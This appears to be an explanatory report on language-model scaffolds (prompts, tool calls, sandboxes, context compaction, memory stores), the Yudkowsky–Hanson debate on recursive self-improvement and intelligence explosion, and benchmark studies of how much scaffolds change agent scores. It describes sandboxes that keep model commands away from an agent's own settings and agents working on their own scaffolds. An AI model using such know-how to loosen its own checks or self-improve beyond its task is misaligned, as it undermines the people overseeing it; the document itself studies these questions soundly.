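# Scaffolds, tools and retrieval: part of an AI's mind or part of its environment?

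## What is a scaffold, and what else surrounds a language model?

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one through ordinary software that gives the model instructions, runs programs that the model calls, searches files, and cuts old text when there is too much of it. Engineers call this software a scaffold. They can change what the whole system achieves by rewriting the scaffold, without changing the network. People disagree about whether such a change improves the AI or only its surroundings, and the answer affects forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself.

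### The model on its own

A model has an architecture, which is a fixed recipe of arithmetic, and weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that the recipe uses. A training program sets the weights by running huge amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Further rounds of training then reward useful answers. What the model has learned about grammar, Python or French history is spread across the weights, with no separate entry for each fact. When training ends, the developer saves the weights, and ordinary use reads them without changing them.

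When a program calls the model, it turns the input text into tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words), the model produces output tokens one at a time, and the program turns those back into text. Every model has a context window, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. Bolin is an engineer at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex.

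The model has "no memory between calls", according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program sends the start again. By default, a developer's program must send Claude the full conversation history with every request, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*. The developer can also write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and Claude will continue from words it never produced. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, but this transcript is also stored outside the model's weights, and it expires five minutes after the last request.

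### What the word "scaffold" covers

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own products, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

"Harness" and "wrapper" are other words for the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on public test results, use all three interchangeably. Some writers distinguish "scaffold" from "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the loop that runs it. Barbaste and colleagues, when they distinguish the two, put the loop in the scaffold and use "harness" for the finished product. These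 definitions contradict each other about where the loop belongs, which suggests that the choice of word matters little. The only term likely to cause real confusion is "evaluation harness", which means a test rig that runs a whole agent through set tasks and scores it.

The important distinction is between the weights and what lies outside them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes scaffolding as ways of extending a model after training, typically excluding fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the weights. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses a narrower definition that counts only the fixed parts outside the weights, such as the system prompt and the code that routes tool calls. A note that an agent writes while working would fall outside this definition. It is useful to treat such notes as data and the rule for saving them as part of the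 scaffold.

Scaffolds vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program, is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, while the largest commercial agents have about a million lines. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared thirteen open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 to 37. Aider has none, and its user does all the navigating.

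### Fixing one bug, step by step

Suppose a programmer types a request into a coding agent: the calendar page crashes on 29 February, please fix it.

The scaffold first builds the prompt, which is all the text sent to the model in one call. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, OpenAI's server supplies a system message, and the Codex program on the programmer's machine supplies standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The program then adds a note on permissions, any instructions that the programmer's team keeps in project files, the current folder, and finally the programmer's message. Each message has a role that determines how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. People usually call the standing instructions at the top the system prompt. OpenAI ships a default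 version with Codex, and the programmer can replace it by changing a line in a settings file. The model receives all of this as finished text and cannot change it during the call.

The model now outputs either a message to the programmer, which would end the turn, or a tool call. The model can't open a file by itself, but it can make a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool (here the shell, which runs typed commands) and gives a command, such as a search of the project for the code that handles dates. At this point the tool call is only text that the scaffold has received.

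The scaffold then executes the call or declines to, and the user can influence which. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, has a read-only mode, a default mode that asks the user to approve each tool call, and a mode that approves every call automatically. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, an area isolated by the operating system, and makes the folders that hold its own settings read-only there. Commands from the model can therefore rewrite the calendar code but not those settings.

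The search is a simple case of retrieval, which means finding relevant items in a body of stored text and giving them to the model. The body of text is called the datastore, and in this example it is the project folder. Many retrieval systems outside programming search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. Barbaste and colleagues found no use of embeddings for looking up code in their eleven agents, which use plain text search and similar exact methods.

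The scaffold appends the search result to the record and calls the model again with the whole record. Each call is a fresh start with a longer prompt. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about 5 million. Codex keeps each old prompt as the exact beginning of the next one so that the server can reuse its earlier computation, which saves work but gives the model no new information.

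With the right file in the record, the model writes an edit. Claude Code's editing tool takes the old text and its replacement, and returns an error unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If the edit succeeds, it changes the programmer's disk, which is part of neither the scaffold's code nor the model's weights. The tests then run and fail, the scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the model tries again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a bug fix as a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result, and repeats.

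The decision to run the tests may have come from the model, which wrote the command, or from the team, through a line in its project instructions. Or the scaffold's code may force a test after every edit, whatever the model writes. Rombaut treats the line in the instructions file as configuration and the forced test as architecture. The behaviour can look identical from outside, but the programmer can delete the line in seconds and would have to reprogram the agent to remove the forced test.

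After enough rounds, the record approaches the limit of the context window. Anthropic gives a reason to trim it even earlier, which is that the model recalls details less accurately as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. The usual remedy is compaction. Claude Code, for example, keeps a running estimate of the token count. When the estimate comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, the scaffold strips out images, has the model summarise the conversation, replaces the old record with the summary and reloads up to five files. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined work roughly this way.

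The model writes the summary, but the scaffold's code determines when it does so, what instructions it gets, and what else is kept. Mistral Vibe, the agent of the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary so that the original goal stays in view. Hermes, an open-source agent, closes the old session and keeps it on disk, where a later search can find it. Mini-SWE-agent trims nothing, and Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of three scaffolds, that its attempt at a task stops when the history outgrows the window. The model loses anything left out of the summary unless something outside the model keeps a copy and fetches it.

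Along the way, suppose, the model has worked out that this project's tests pass only when the clock is set to London time. That fact is in the context and nowhere else. To have it tomorrow, the agent needs a memory store: notes or records that it writes during its work and that the scaffold puts into later prompts. Claude Code keeps a folder of such facts for each project. The designs differ mostly in who writes and who checks:

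- In Codex, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions, and a second agent, without network access, merges them into files. Nobody has to approve the result.
- In Gemini CLI, the model can edit a notes file directly, while proposals from a background agent wait in an inbox until the user accepts them.
- Hermes allows two small files, of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. A note written in mid-session reaches the disk at once, but the prompt keeps the copy from the start of the session, so the note has no effect until a later one.

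As the Hermes case shows, "memory" here depends on the scaffold, because a saved note has no effect until a program places it in a prompt.

Once the tests pass, the model writes a message with no tool call, and the loop ends. The calendar code has changed, there is a new note on disk, and a transcript may remain, but the model's weights are unchanged.

### The parts compared

The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

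| Part | Where it is | Time and cost of a change | Can the model edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files on the developer's servers, or on the user's machine for open models | Months and very large sums for a new model; hours to days for fine-tuning | Not in ordinary use |
| System prompt and project instructions | Text files that come with the scaffold or the project | Minutes, at almost no cost | Only where it has write access to the file |
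| Scaffold code | A program on the user's machine or a server | Hours to weeks of programming | Only with write access to the code, and usually with effect after a restart |
| Tools | Programs on the same machine or across a network | Minutes to connect one, days to write one | It can write and run new programs; the scaffold keeps the official list |
| Context | The running record that each call sends again | Seconds, plus the price of the tokens | It adds to the record with each output; the scaffold decides what stays |
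| Memory store | Files or a database | Seconds | Usually, in some systems after a person approves |
| Datastore for retrieval | A folder, database or search index | Seconds for one document, longer to index a large collection | Only if a tool lets it write there |

The component in the first row is much harder to change than the others. Hugging Face notes that fixing a mistake in the text a model receives during training means retraining the model, while fixing the same mistake in a deployed agent means editing the prompt and redeploying. Liu and Han cite a study which found that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. Gundlach and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to train a large model from scratch to suit one particular scaffold.

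Most entries in the last column depend on permissions, which a user can quickly loosen, and even the "not" in the first row has an exception. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own fine-tuning data and the training that follows permanently changes its weights. Ordinary coding agents can't change their weights this way, and they save what they learn to files instead.

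Suppose an engineer writes a better rule for trimming the context, or the agent leaves itself a better note, and the calendar now gets fixed where before there was a crash. Has the AI improved, even though its weights are the same?

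## Why would it matter whether an improvement is to the mind or to its tools?

The distinction matters in a long-running argument about how fast AI could improve itself, though it hardly matters to the programmer with the broken calendar, whose page loads again either way. One side of the argument holds that humans have only ever improved their tools, that an AI could improve its own mind, and that improving a mind could be far faster than improving tools.

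### Is human history a precedent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People learn, practise and pass on what they know, and one discovery can make the next easier. But the brain that makes the discoveries is much the same as it was 10,000 years ago. Language and science gave it better material to work on, but didn't change its structure or speed up its slow neurons. Yudkowsky sees something similar in evolution. One adaptation makes another possible, while mutation and selection continue as before. A few rare innovations, such as sexual reproduction, sped the process up, but it still worked without foresight.

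An AI might rewrite the code that does its thinking, which neither of them has done. The new code would then be better at the next rewrite. This is recursive self-improvement, and it might lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence that feeds itself. In a 2012 paper quoted in the philosopher Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon write that a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

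Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. How fast a process speeds itself up depends on whether its improvements reach the part that makes improvements.
2. In human history, that part is the brain, and the improvements have not reached it.
3. An AI's improvements could reach the corresponding part of the AI.
4. So the pace of human progress tells us little about the pace of AI progress.

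The conclusion removes a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be fast. It also depends heavily on step 2. If the thing that makes discoveries is a brain together with its notebooks, laboratories and computers, then humans have been rebuilding it for thousands of years, and history is a precedent after all.

### Why Douglas Engelbart did not take over the world

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the argument at this point in November 2008, in a series of blog posts to which Yudkowsky replied. The exchange fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.)

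Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes those tools help improve the first ones. Faster computers, for example, help engineers design better chips, which make computers faster. Hanson thinks that such loops contribute to ordinary economic growth, and that an especially favourable burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. He counts at most three bursts in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that will produce such a burst inside one firm. It plans to keep its main improvements secret, use them to improve the tools again, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

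The next day he gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, wrote a report called "Augmenting Human Intellect", which proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He then led a skilled team that spent years building these tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. This group was as well placed as anyone has been to attempt the UberTool plan.

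Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) describes how the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better if it had traveled forward in time to see modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to succeed with a plan that looks hopeless for UberTool.

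Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left most of the work of thinking unchanged. He argued that people notice the visible parts of thinking, such as words and the order of paragraphs, but overlook the processing that produces them. For example, people can choose to say the word "apple", but they can't inspect the visual processing that lets them picture an apple upside down, and they knew about apples long before they knew they had a visual cortex.

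Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen beats retyping a page. But suppose he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's labour goes into using the typewriter. For a report that takes 100 hours, he might think the typewriter takes up 20 of them when it really takes up 2. A perfect word processor would then save 2 hours, and the writer would still spend 98 finding good arguments and good sentences. In Yudkowsky's version, an expected improvement of 20% becomes an actual improvement of 2%. He made these numbers up to illustrate the mistake and did not base them on measurements of how writers spend their time.

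Yudkowsky had earlier suggested, trying to be generous, that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage. Hanson found such low figures hard to believe. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern software was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong thing to measure. He said computers obviously help a great deal with some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but the part of the gain that matters is the part people can reinvest in better tools, which can then make still better tools. He asked whether computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and admitted that he did not know.

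Yudkowsky also attributed Engelbart's failure to his dependence on outside technology. A small firm gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Engelbart could write better software, but he bought his hardware and electricity from other companies and could not speed them up. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if an UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual work done outside the firm.

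Yudkowsky jokingly imagined that each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. If such a mouse would have changed everything, even though it is outside the head, then what matters is how much a change helps with finding the next change, not where the changed part is located. The line between mind and tools is then a rule of thumb, which says that changes to a mind usually help much more with this than changes to its tools. Hanson questioned even the rule of thumb. He pointed out that many innovations add to the list of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition makes further growth easier, so he asked why only changes to mental architecture should be called "recursive".

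### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky expressed the difference using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. Applied to AI, it is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces.

Suppose that an engineer makes an improvement of size *a*. It leads to a further improvement of size *ka*, which leads to another of size *k*²*a*, and so on. The total is

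S = a + ka + k²a + k³a + ...

Multiplying everything by *k* gives

kS = ka + k²a + k³a + ...

Every term on the second line also appears on the first, so subtracting one from the other leaves S − kS = a, and therefore

S = a / (1 − k).

This works only when *k* is below 1, because the terms then shrink towards zero. If *k* is 1, each round adds as much as the one before and the total grows without limit, and if *k* is higher, each round adds more than the last.

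The table starts from an improvement of 20 points on some scale.

| k | Successive improvements | Total in the end | Rounds needed for nine tenths of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20, 2, 0.2, ... | 22.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, ... | 40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2, 14.6, ... | 200 | 22 |
| 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20, ... | no limit | – |

Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 does not quite double the total, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by five. Someone who mistakes a *k* of 0.8 for 0.9 overestimates the total twofold. A process with a *k* of 0.9 looks much like a runaway for its first few rounds, because each gain is only 10% smaller than the one before, as when a gain of 20 is followed by one of 18.

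Yudkowsky's own example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to do the same thing faster. An engineer can run one on its own code. This usually gives a single gain, because a faster compiler still makes the same optimisations. But if the compiler lacks the time to try every optimisation available to it, extra speed lets it find a few more. Yudkowsky supposes a first gain of 20%, with the total rising to 24% on the next pass and 24.8% on the one after, up to a ceiling of 25%. This is the series with *k* = 0.2, since 20 / 0.8 = 25.

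Yudkowsky illustrated the other side of the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. The physicists slowly added layers of graphite and uranium, and nothing dramatic happened until *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission triggered, passed 1. At 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement can also build up smoothly and then jump, because an improvement that triggers 1.0006 further improvements is hugely different from one that triggers 0.9994.

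The moral is correct in the long run, but it doesn't specify how long that takes. After 1,200 rounds, a chain at 1.0006 has added up to only about twice as much as a chain at 0.9994. In Fermi's reactor, a round took about a tenth of a second, so 1,200 rounds took two minutes. If each round were a month of engineering, they would take a century. A small fraction of the reactor's neutrons arrived after a delay of several seconds, and without them the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Most of the debate over the mind and its tools has been about *k* alone, but a forecast also needs the length of a round.

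Progress can be very quick without an explosion. When *k* is below 1, each improvement sets off a chain of smaller ones that dies out, but engineers keep adding new improvements. If they add one of size *a* in every round, the system eventually gains *a*/(1 − *k*) per round. With *k* at 0.5, it progresses twice as fast as the engineers alone would have managed, and with *k* at 0.9, ten times as fast. It would still slow to a halt if the engineers stopped.

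The formula assumes that *k* stays constant, but there is no reason to expect this in real projects. When Yudkowsky described a firm like Engelbart's, he imagined a 50% gain leading to a 10% gain and then a 1% gain, so that *k* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in a single step. *k* could also rise if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The units are also a problem, because a 20% gain in typing speed and a 20% gain in the ability to invent software are written as the same figure. Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart was that people confuse these two kinds of gain.

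Changing the mind does not guarantee a high *k* either. Yudkowsky's example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for inventing new rules, which it could also modify. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. It won a championship at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky called it more recursive, in an important sense, than either humans or natural selection. Yet its progress stalled, even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight and searched more or less blindly, though Hanson complained that he had ignored Lenat's own explanation. Whatever the cause, step 3 of the argument can be true of a system without an explosion following.

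### What if the tools were always part of the mind?

Several critics accept that self-improvement is powerful but deny that it would be new. The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that large groups of people working with computers are already superhuman intelligences. His example is Intel, which designs chips on computers. Faster chips let those computers run better simulations and take over more of the human designers' work. But as Intel, Google and most other large technology companies have got bigger, their percentage growth has slowed. Naam concludes that a feedback loop like this doesn't have to run away, because other forces slow it.

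Intel is a good example of a loop, but company growth is a poor measure of the loop's strength. A firm's sales can slow because it has already reached most of its customers, even while its engineers keep getting better at designing chips. To estimate *k*, one would want to know how much faster the same engineers design a chip with new computers than with ten-year-old ones, and how much of that advantage carries over to the next generation.

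Vinding adds that Intel depends entirely on a world economy of which it is a tiny part. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, bottlenecks such as hardware production and energy would soon appear. This is close to Yudkowsky's own account of Engelbart, in which a firm that makes 1% of the progress it uses can't get far ahead of everyone else. They disagree about whether an AI could make the other 99% itself. Yudkowsky thinks it might, because most of that work is intellectual labour, which an AI could do. Vinding replies that chip factories and power stations would still take time to build.

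The AI researcher François Chollet made the broadest case in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). He argues that intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in tools, other people, notation and accumulated knowledge, and that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a discovery than a single transistor does to a chip. In his view, civilisation is the system that improves itself. It has done so for a very long time, and he reckons its ability to solve problems has grown only linearly. He also notes that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and he expects the same of future AIs.

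In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes these passages and objects to most of them, though he warns that AI is outside his competence. He points out that population and output per person have grown exponentially, and that the growth looks slow only from within one lifetime. Einstein was a patent clerk when he worked out special relativity. Many physicists had more time, more colleagues and better libraries, so external resources can't explain why he was the one who did it. Once somebody builds an AI that can do research, they can run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a gifted human.

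The Einstein example supports less than Crivello wants. It shows that differences between brains matter when the surrounding knowledge is the same, but not that the knowledge was unimportant, since Einstein would not have found relativity if he had been born in 1500. Both seem necessary, and which one limits progress can change from one decade to the next. The point about copying is stronger because it doesn't depend on where intelligence is located. Chollet's observation about billions of brains is the weakest part of his case, since he says himself that people build things together.

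Yudkowsky had granted part of this in 2008, when he wrote that humanity is already exploding compared with the rest of the biosphere. He asked whether one AI could do the same relative to human society. The historical record doesn't settle that question, because people, tools and knowledge all grew together, and the record contains no case in which somebody improved the brain while the rest stayed the same.

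Vinding goes further than Chollet and rejects the distinction itself. He thinks it is "tools all the way down": RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built brain structures, which are tools too. On this view, a brain is a necessary part of a large toolkit, and no special ingredient called intelligence directs everything else. (Philosophers who defend the "extended mind" reach a related view through different arguments, counting some notebooks as parts of their owners' minds.) Vinding may be right, but Yudkowsky's argument would still mostly hold. Some tools help far more than others with making the next tool, and one can state the argument about *k* without using the word "mind".

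### Where a scaffold would fall

These arguments leave three positions on what a better scaffold means.

Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon think that improving a mind is different from improving its tools, and that human progress has come from better tools, so an AI that improved its own mind would be doing something new. Naam, Chollet and Vinding think that the distinction doesn't exist or doesn't matter, so the slow and uneven progress of technology is the best available guide to AI progress. Hanson's view is close to theirs, since he treats changing mental architecture as one more of the many kinds of change that people have learned to make.

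One can also accept Yudkowsky's distinction and count today's scaffolds as tools. Nobody could have taken this position in the 2008 debate, because language-model agents did not exist. It requires only his premise and the fact that a better scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged. On this view, Claude Code is to Claude roughly what the word processor was to a writer. It removes a lot of friction and makes the results look much better, but the hard part of the work still happens in the model, which it does not change.

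How well the comparison holds is less obvious than it sounds. Yudkowsky drew up a ladder of five levels on which changes higher up have wider effects:

- the process that wired the brain, which is evolution
- the brain's own hidden algorithms
- know-how about using the brain, such as scientific method
- ordinary knowledge, such as how much weight steel can bear
- particular problems, such as building a bridge

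Much of a language model's world is easy to place on this ladder. Training corresponds to evolution, and the weights to the brain. A line in the system prompt that tells the model to test every edit looks like know-how, a datastore holds ordinary knowledge, and the broken calendar is a particular problem. The scaffold's loop, which controls what the model reads and what stays in the record, is harder to place. In a person, the brain does much of this itself, by directing attention and by remembering or forgetting. A new rule for trimming the context might therefore belong on the second rung, with the weights, or on the third, with the instruction to test every edit.

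The multiplication factor, *k*, gives a way to approach the question without settling whether a scaffold is part of an AI's mind. Suppose that a better trimming rule lets a coding agent complete 20% more tasks, and that engineers then use the agent to work on its own scaffold, as some already do. If the next change, which the agent could not have found before, adds another 2%, then *k* is about 0.1 and the scaffold behaves like Engelbart's mouse. If it adds 18%, *k* is about 0.9 and the scaffold has the effect Yudkowsky expected only from changes to a mind. Estimating *k* requires the size of the original gain and the share of it that carries over into the next one. Yudkowsky had to invent both numbers for Engelbart, but for scaffolds researchers have at least measured the size of the gain.

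## How much can results change when only the scaffold changes?

In December 2023, language-model agents were new and weak. The agents in one evaluation could find a password in a set of files but could not set up a Bitcoin wallet. That month Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published ways of getting more out of a finished model and tried to put the gains on one scale. They sorted the methods into five kinds:

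- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser that the model learns to use
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved problems or asking it to reason step by step
- scaffolding, by which they meant programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice, where the model writes many answers and a program picks one
- data, which means fine-tuning on better or more plentiful examples

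The survey covers more than scaffolds. Data methods change the model's weights, and so do the three tool methods that Davidson and colleagues examined, because each needs some fine-tuning.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test may be much harder to get than ten on a test of general knowledge. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

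1. Take a model that used an amount of training computation *C*, and measure its score without the method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their examples is a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, which tested two versions of GPT-3 on math word problems, one with about 6 billion weights and one with 175 billion. The small model wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to judge whether an answer was correct, picked the best. Together they outscored the large model, which was fine-tuned on the same problems but had no judge.

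Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Both models saw 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of computation is the ratio of weights, which Davidson and colleagues put at 26. (Dividing 175 billion by 6 billion gives 29, but they elsewhere list the small GPT-3 at 6.7 billion weights, which gives 26.) The small model beat the large one, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26.

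Setting up the method took little computation. Fine-tuning the judge used 7,500 problems with 100 answers each, at about 200 tokens an answer, for a total of 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original 300 billion. But each question then took about 200 times the computation of a single answer, because it required 100 answers and 100 ratings.

The best-known summary of the results is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the research institute Epoch AI's web page on the paper. It reports gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers only the one-time computation for fine-tuning, not the engineers' work or the higher cost of each answer.

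The survey has only one usable number for scaffolding in the narrow sense. Davidson and colleagues list three kinds of scaffolding method but found too little data to calculate a gain for two of them. Their figure for the third kind, agents, comes from LATS, a program that has a model explore a tree of possible next steps, test them and reflect on its failures. On a programming test called HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI has not published the training computation of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

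Davidson and colleagues estimated that the LATS scaffold improved results on a question-answering test as much as a 400-fold increase in training computation would. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on the test by 15 points, so they assumed that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points. LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points, which is 2.6 such steps, and 10 to the power of 2.6 is about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because it extends a line through two data points.

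Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that this weakens their estimates. The inventors of a method can choose tests that favor it, and the models in a comparison may be badly matched. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of at least 9 on several tests from chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. That estimate came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it was. When they repeated the estimate with data on later models and other tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless answer.

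A bare model can't run code or read a website, so no amount of extra training computation would let it match an agent on tasks that require either. The compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for these tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different agent designs on the same tasks instead, and researchers have since done roughly that.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a system that runs many agents through the same tests and records what each run costs. They began with nine models and nine tests, covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

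Most of the scaffolds were specialists, each written for one test. For three of the tests, Kapoor and colleagues also ran a generalist scaffold, which has the same setup everywhere. With the same model, the specialist did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent must reproduce published research results, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where it fixes real bugs in open-source software. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Its savings on the second test may be smaller than listed, because the leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* gives costs without the discount for reusing earlier computation.

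Their main example of a cost difference comes from a web-browsing test. GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with one called BrowserUse cost $1,577 and scored within two percentage points of it. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, this comparison can't show how much of the ninefold difference is due to the scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard after it had grown to 18 models. For each scaffold, they plotted a curve of the best accuracy it reached at each cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, some specialist scaffolds matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of such progress. CORE-Bench Hard is the extreme case. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the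 curves are closer together and cross. Each curve also combines results from many models, so the two results behind a hundredfold gap may come from different models.

### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. The claim comes from a regression, a formula that predicts each result from a few known facts about it. In outline:

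logit(accuracy) = test effect + *b* × log(cost) + (model effect or scaffold effect) + error

The logit of an accuracy *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The test effect measures how hard each test is, and *b* measures how much accuracy tends to rise with spending.

They first fitted the formula with only the test and the cost. Its adjusted R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, less a penalty for each extra term, was 0.519, so the difficulty of the test and the money spent account for about half of the variation. They then added a separate number for each model, and afterwards replaced those with one for each scaffold. The scaffold numbers raised the adjusted R² more. Adding both sets, in either order, gave similar results.

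This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because most scaffolds in the data appear on only one test. A model that is good at programming and bad at browsing gets one number for both, while a scaffold used only on CORE-Bench Hard gets a number fitted to that test alone. This gives scaffolds an advantage in the regression that is unrelated to their importance, and the penalty for extra terms doesn't remove it.

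Each test also compares few scaffolds, often just a specialist and the generalist, so a "scaffold effect" is mostly the difference from that one generalist. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a baseline without tool calls would have made many of the other scaffolds look amazing. Scaffolds therefore seem much more important when the baseline is poor than when it is good.

The choice of models matters in the same way. All 18 came from leading developers. If the leaderboard had included a model from 2019, the models' share of the variation would have risen sharply, even though the scaffolds would have been no worse. Models can also differ widely under the same scaffold. The leaderboard's page on the *Claude Code* scaffold lists four Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, with scores from 42% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.5. The regression shows that scaffolds matter a lot in this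 collection of results, but it can't show whether scaffolds or models matter more in general.

### One model, two scores

A simpler approach is to hold the model fixed and compare its scores under different scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected examples from leaderboards and company reports. The tests in the table below all involve programming or command-line work.

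| Test | Model | Change of scaffold | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | leaderboard's generalist to SWE-Agent | 34% to 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | leaderboard's generalist to SWE-Agent | 12% to 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to the scaffold of its developer, xAI | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | a standard scaffold called SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
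| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | a scaffold before and after automated revision | 69.7% to 77.0% |

The last three gaps are large by the standards of the field. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under the SEAL scaffold, and moving one of them to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

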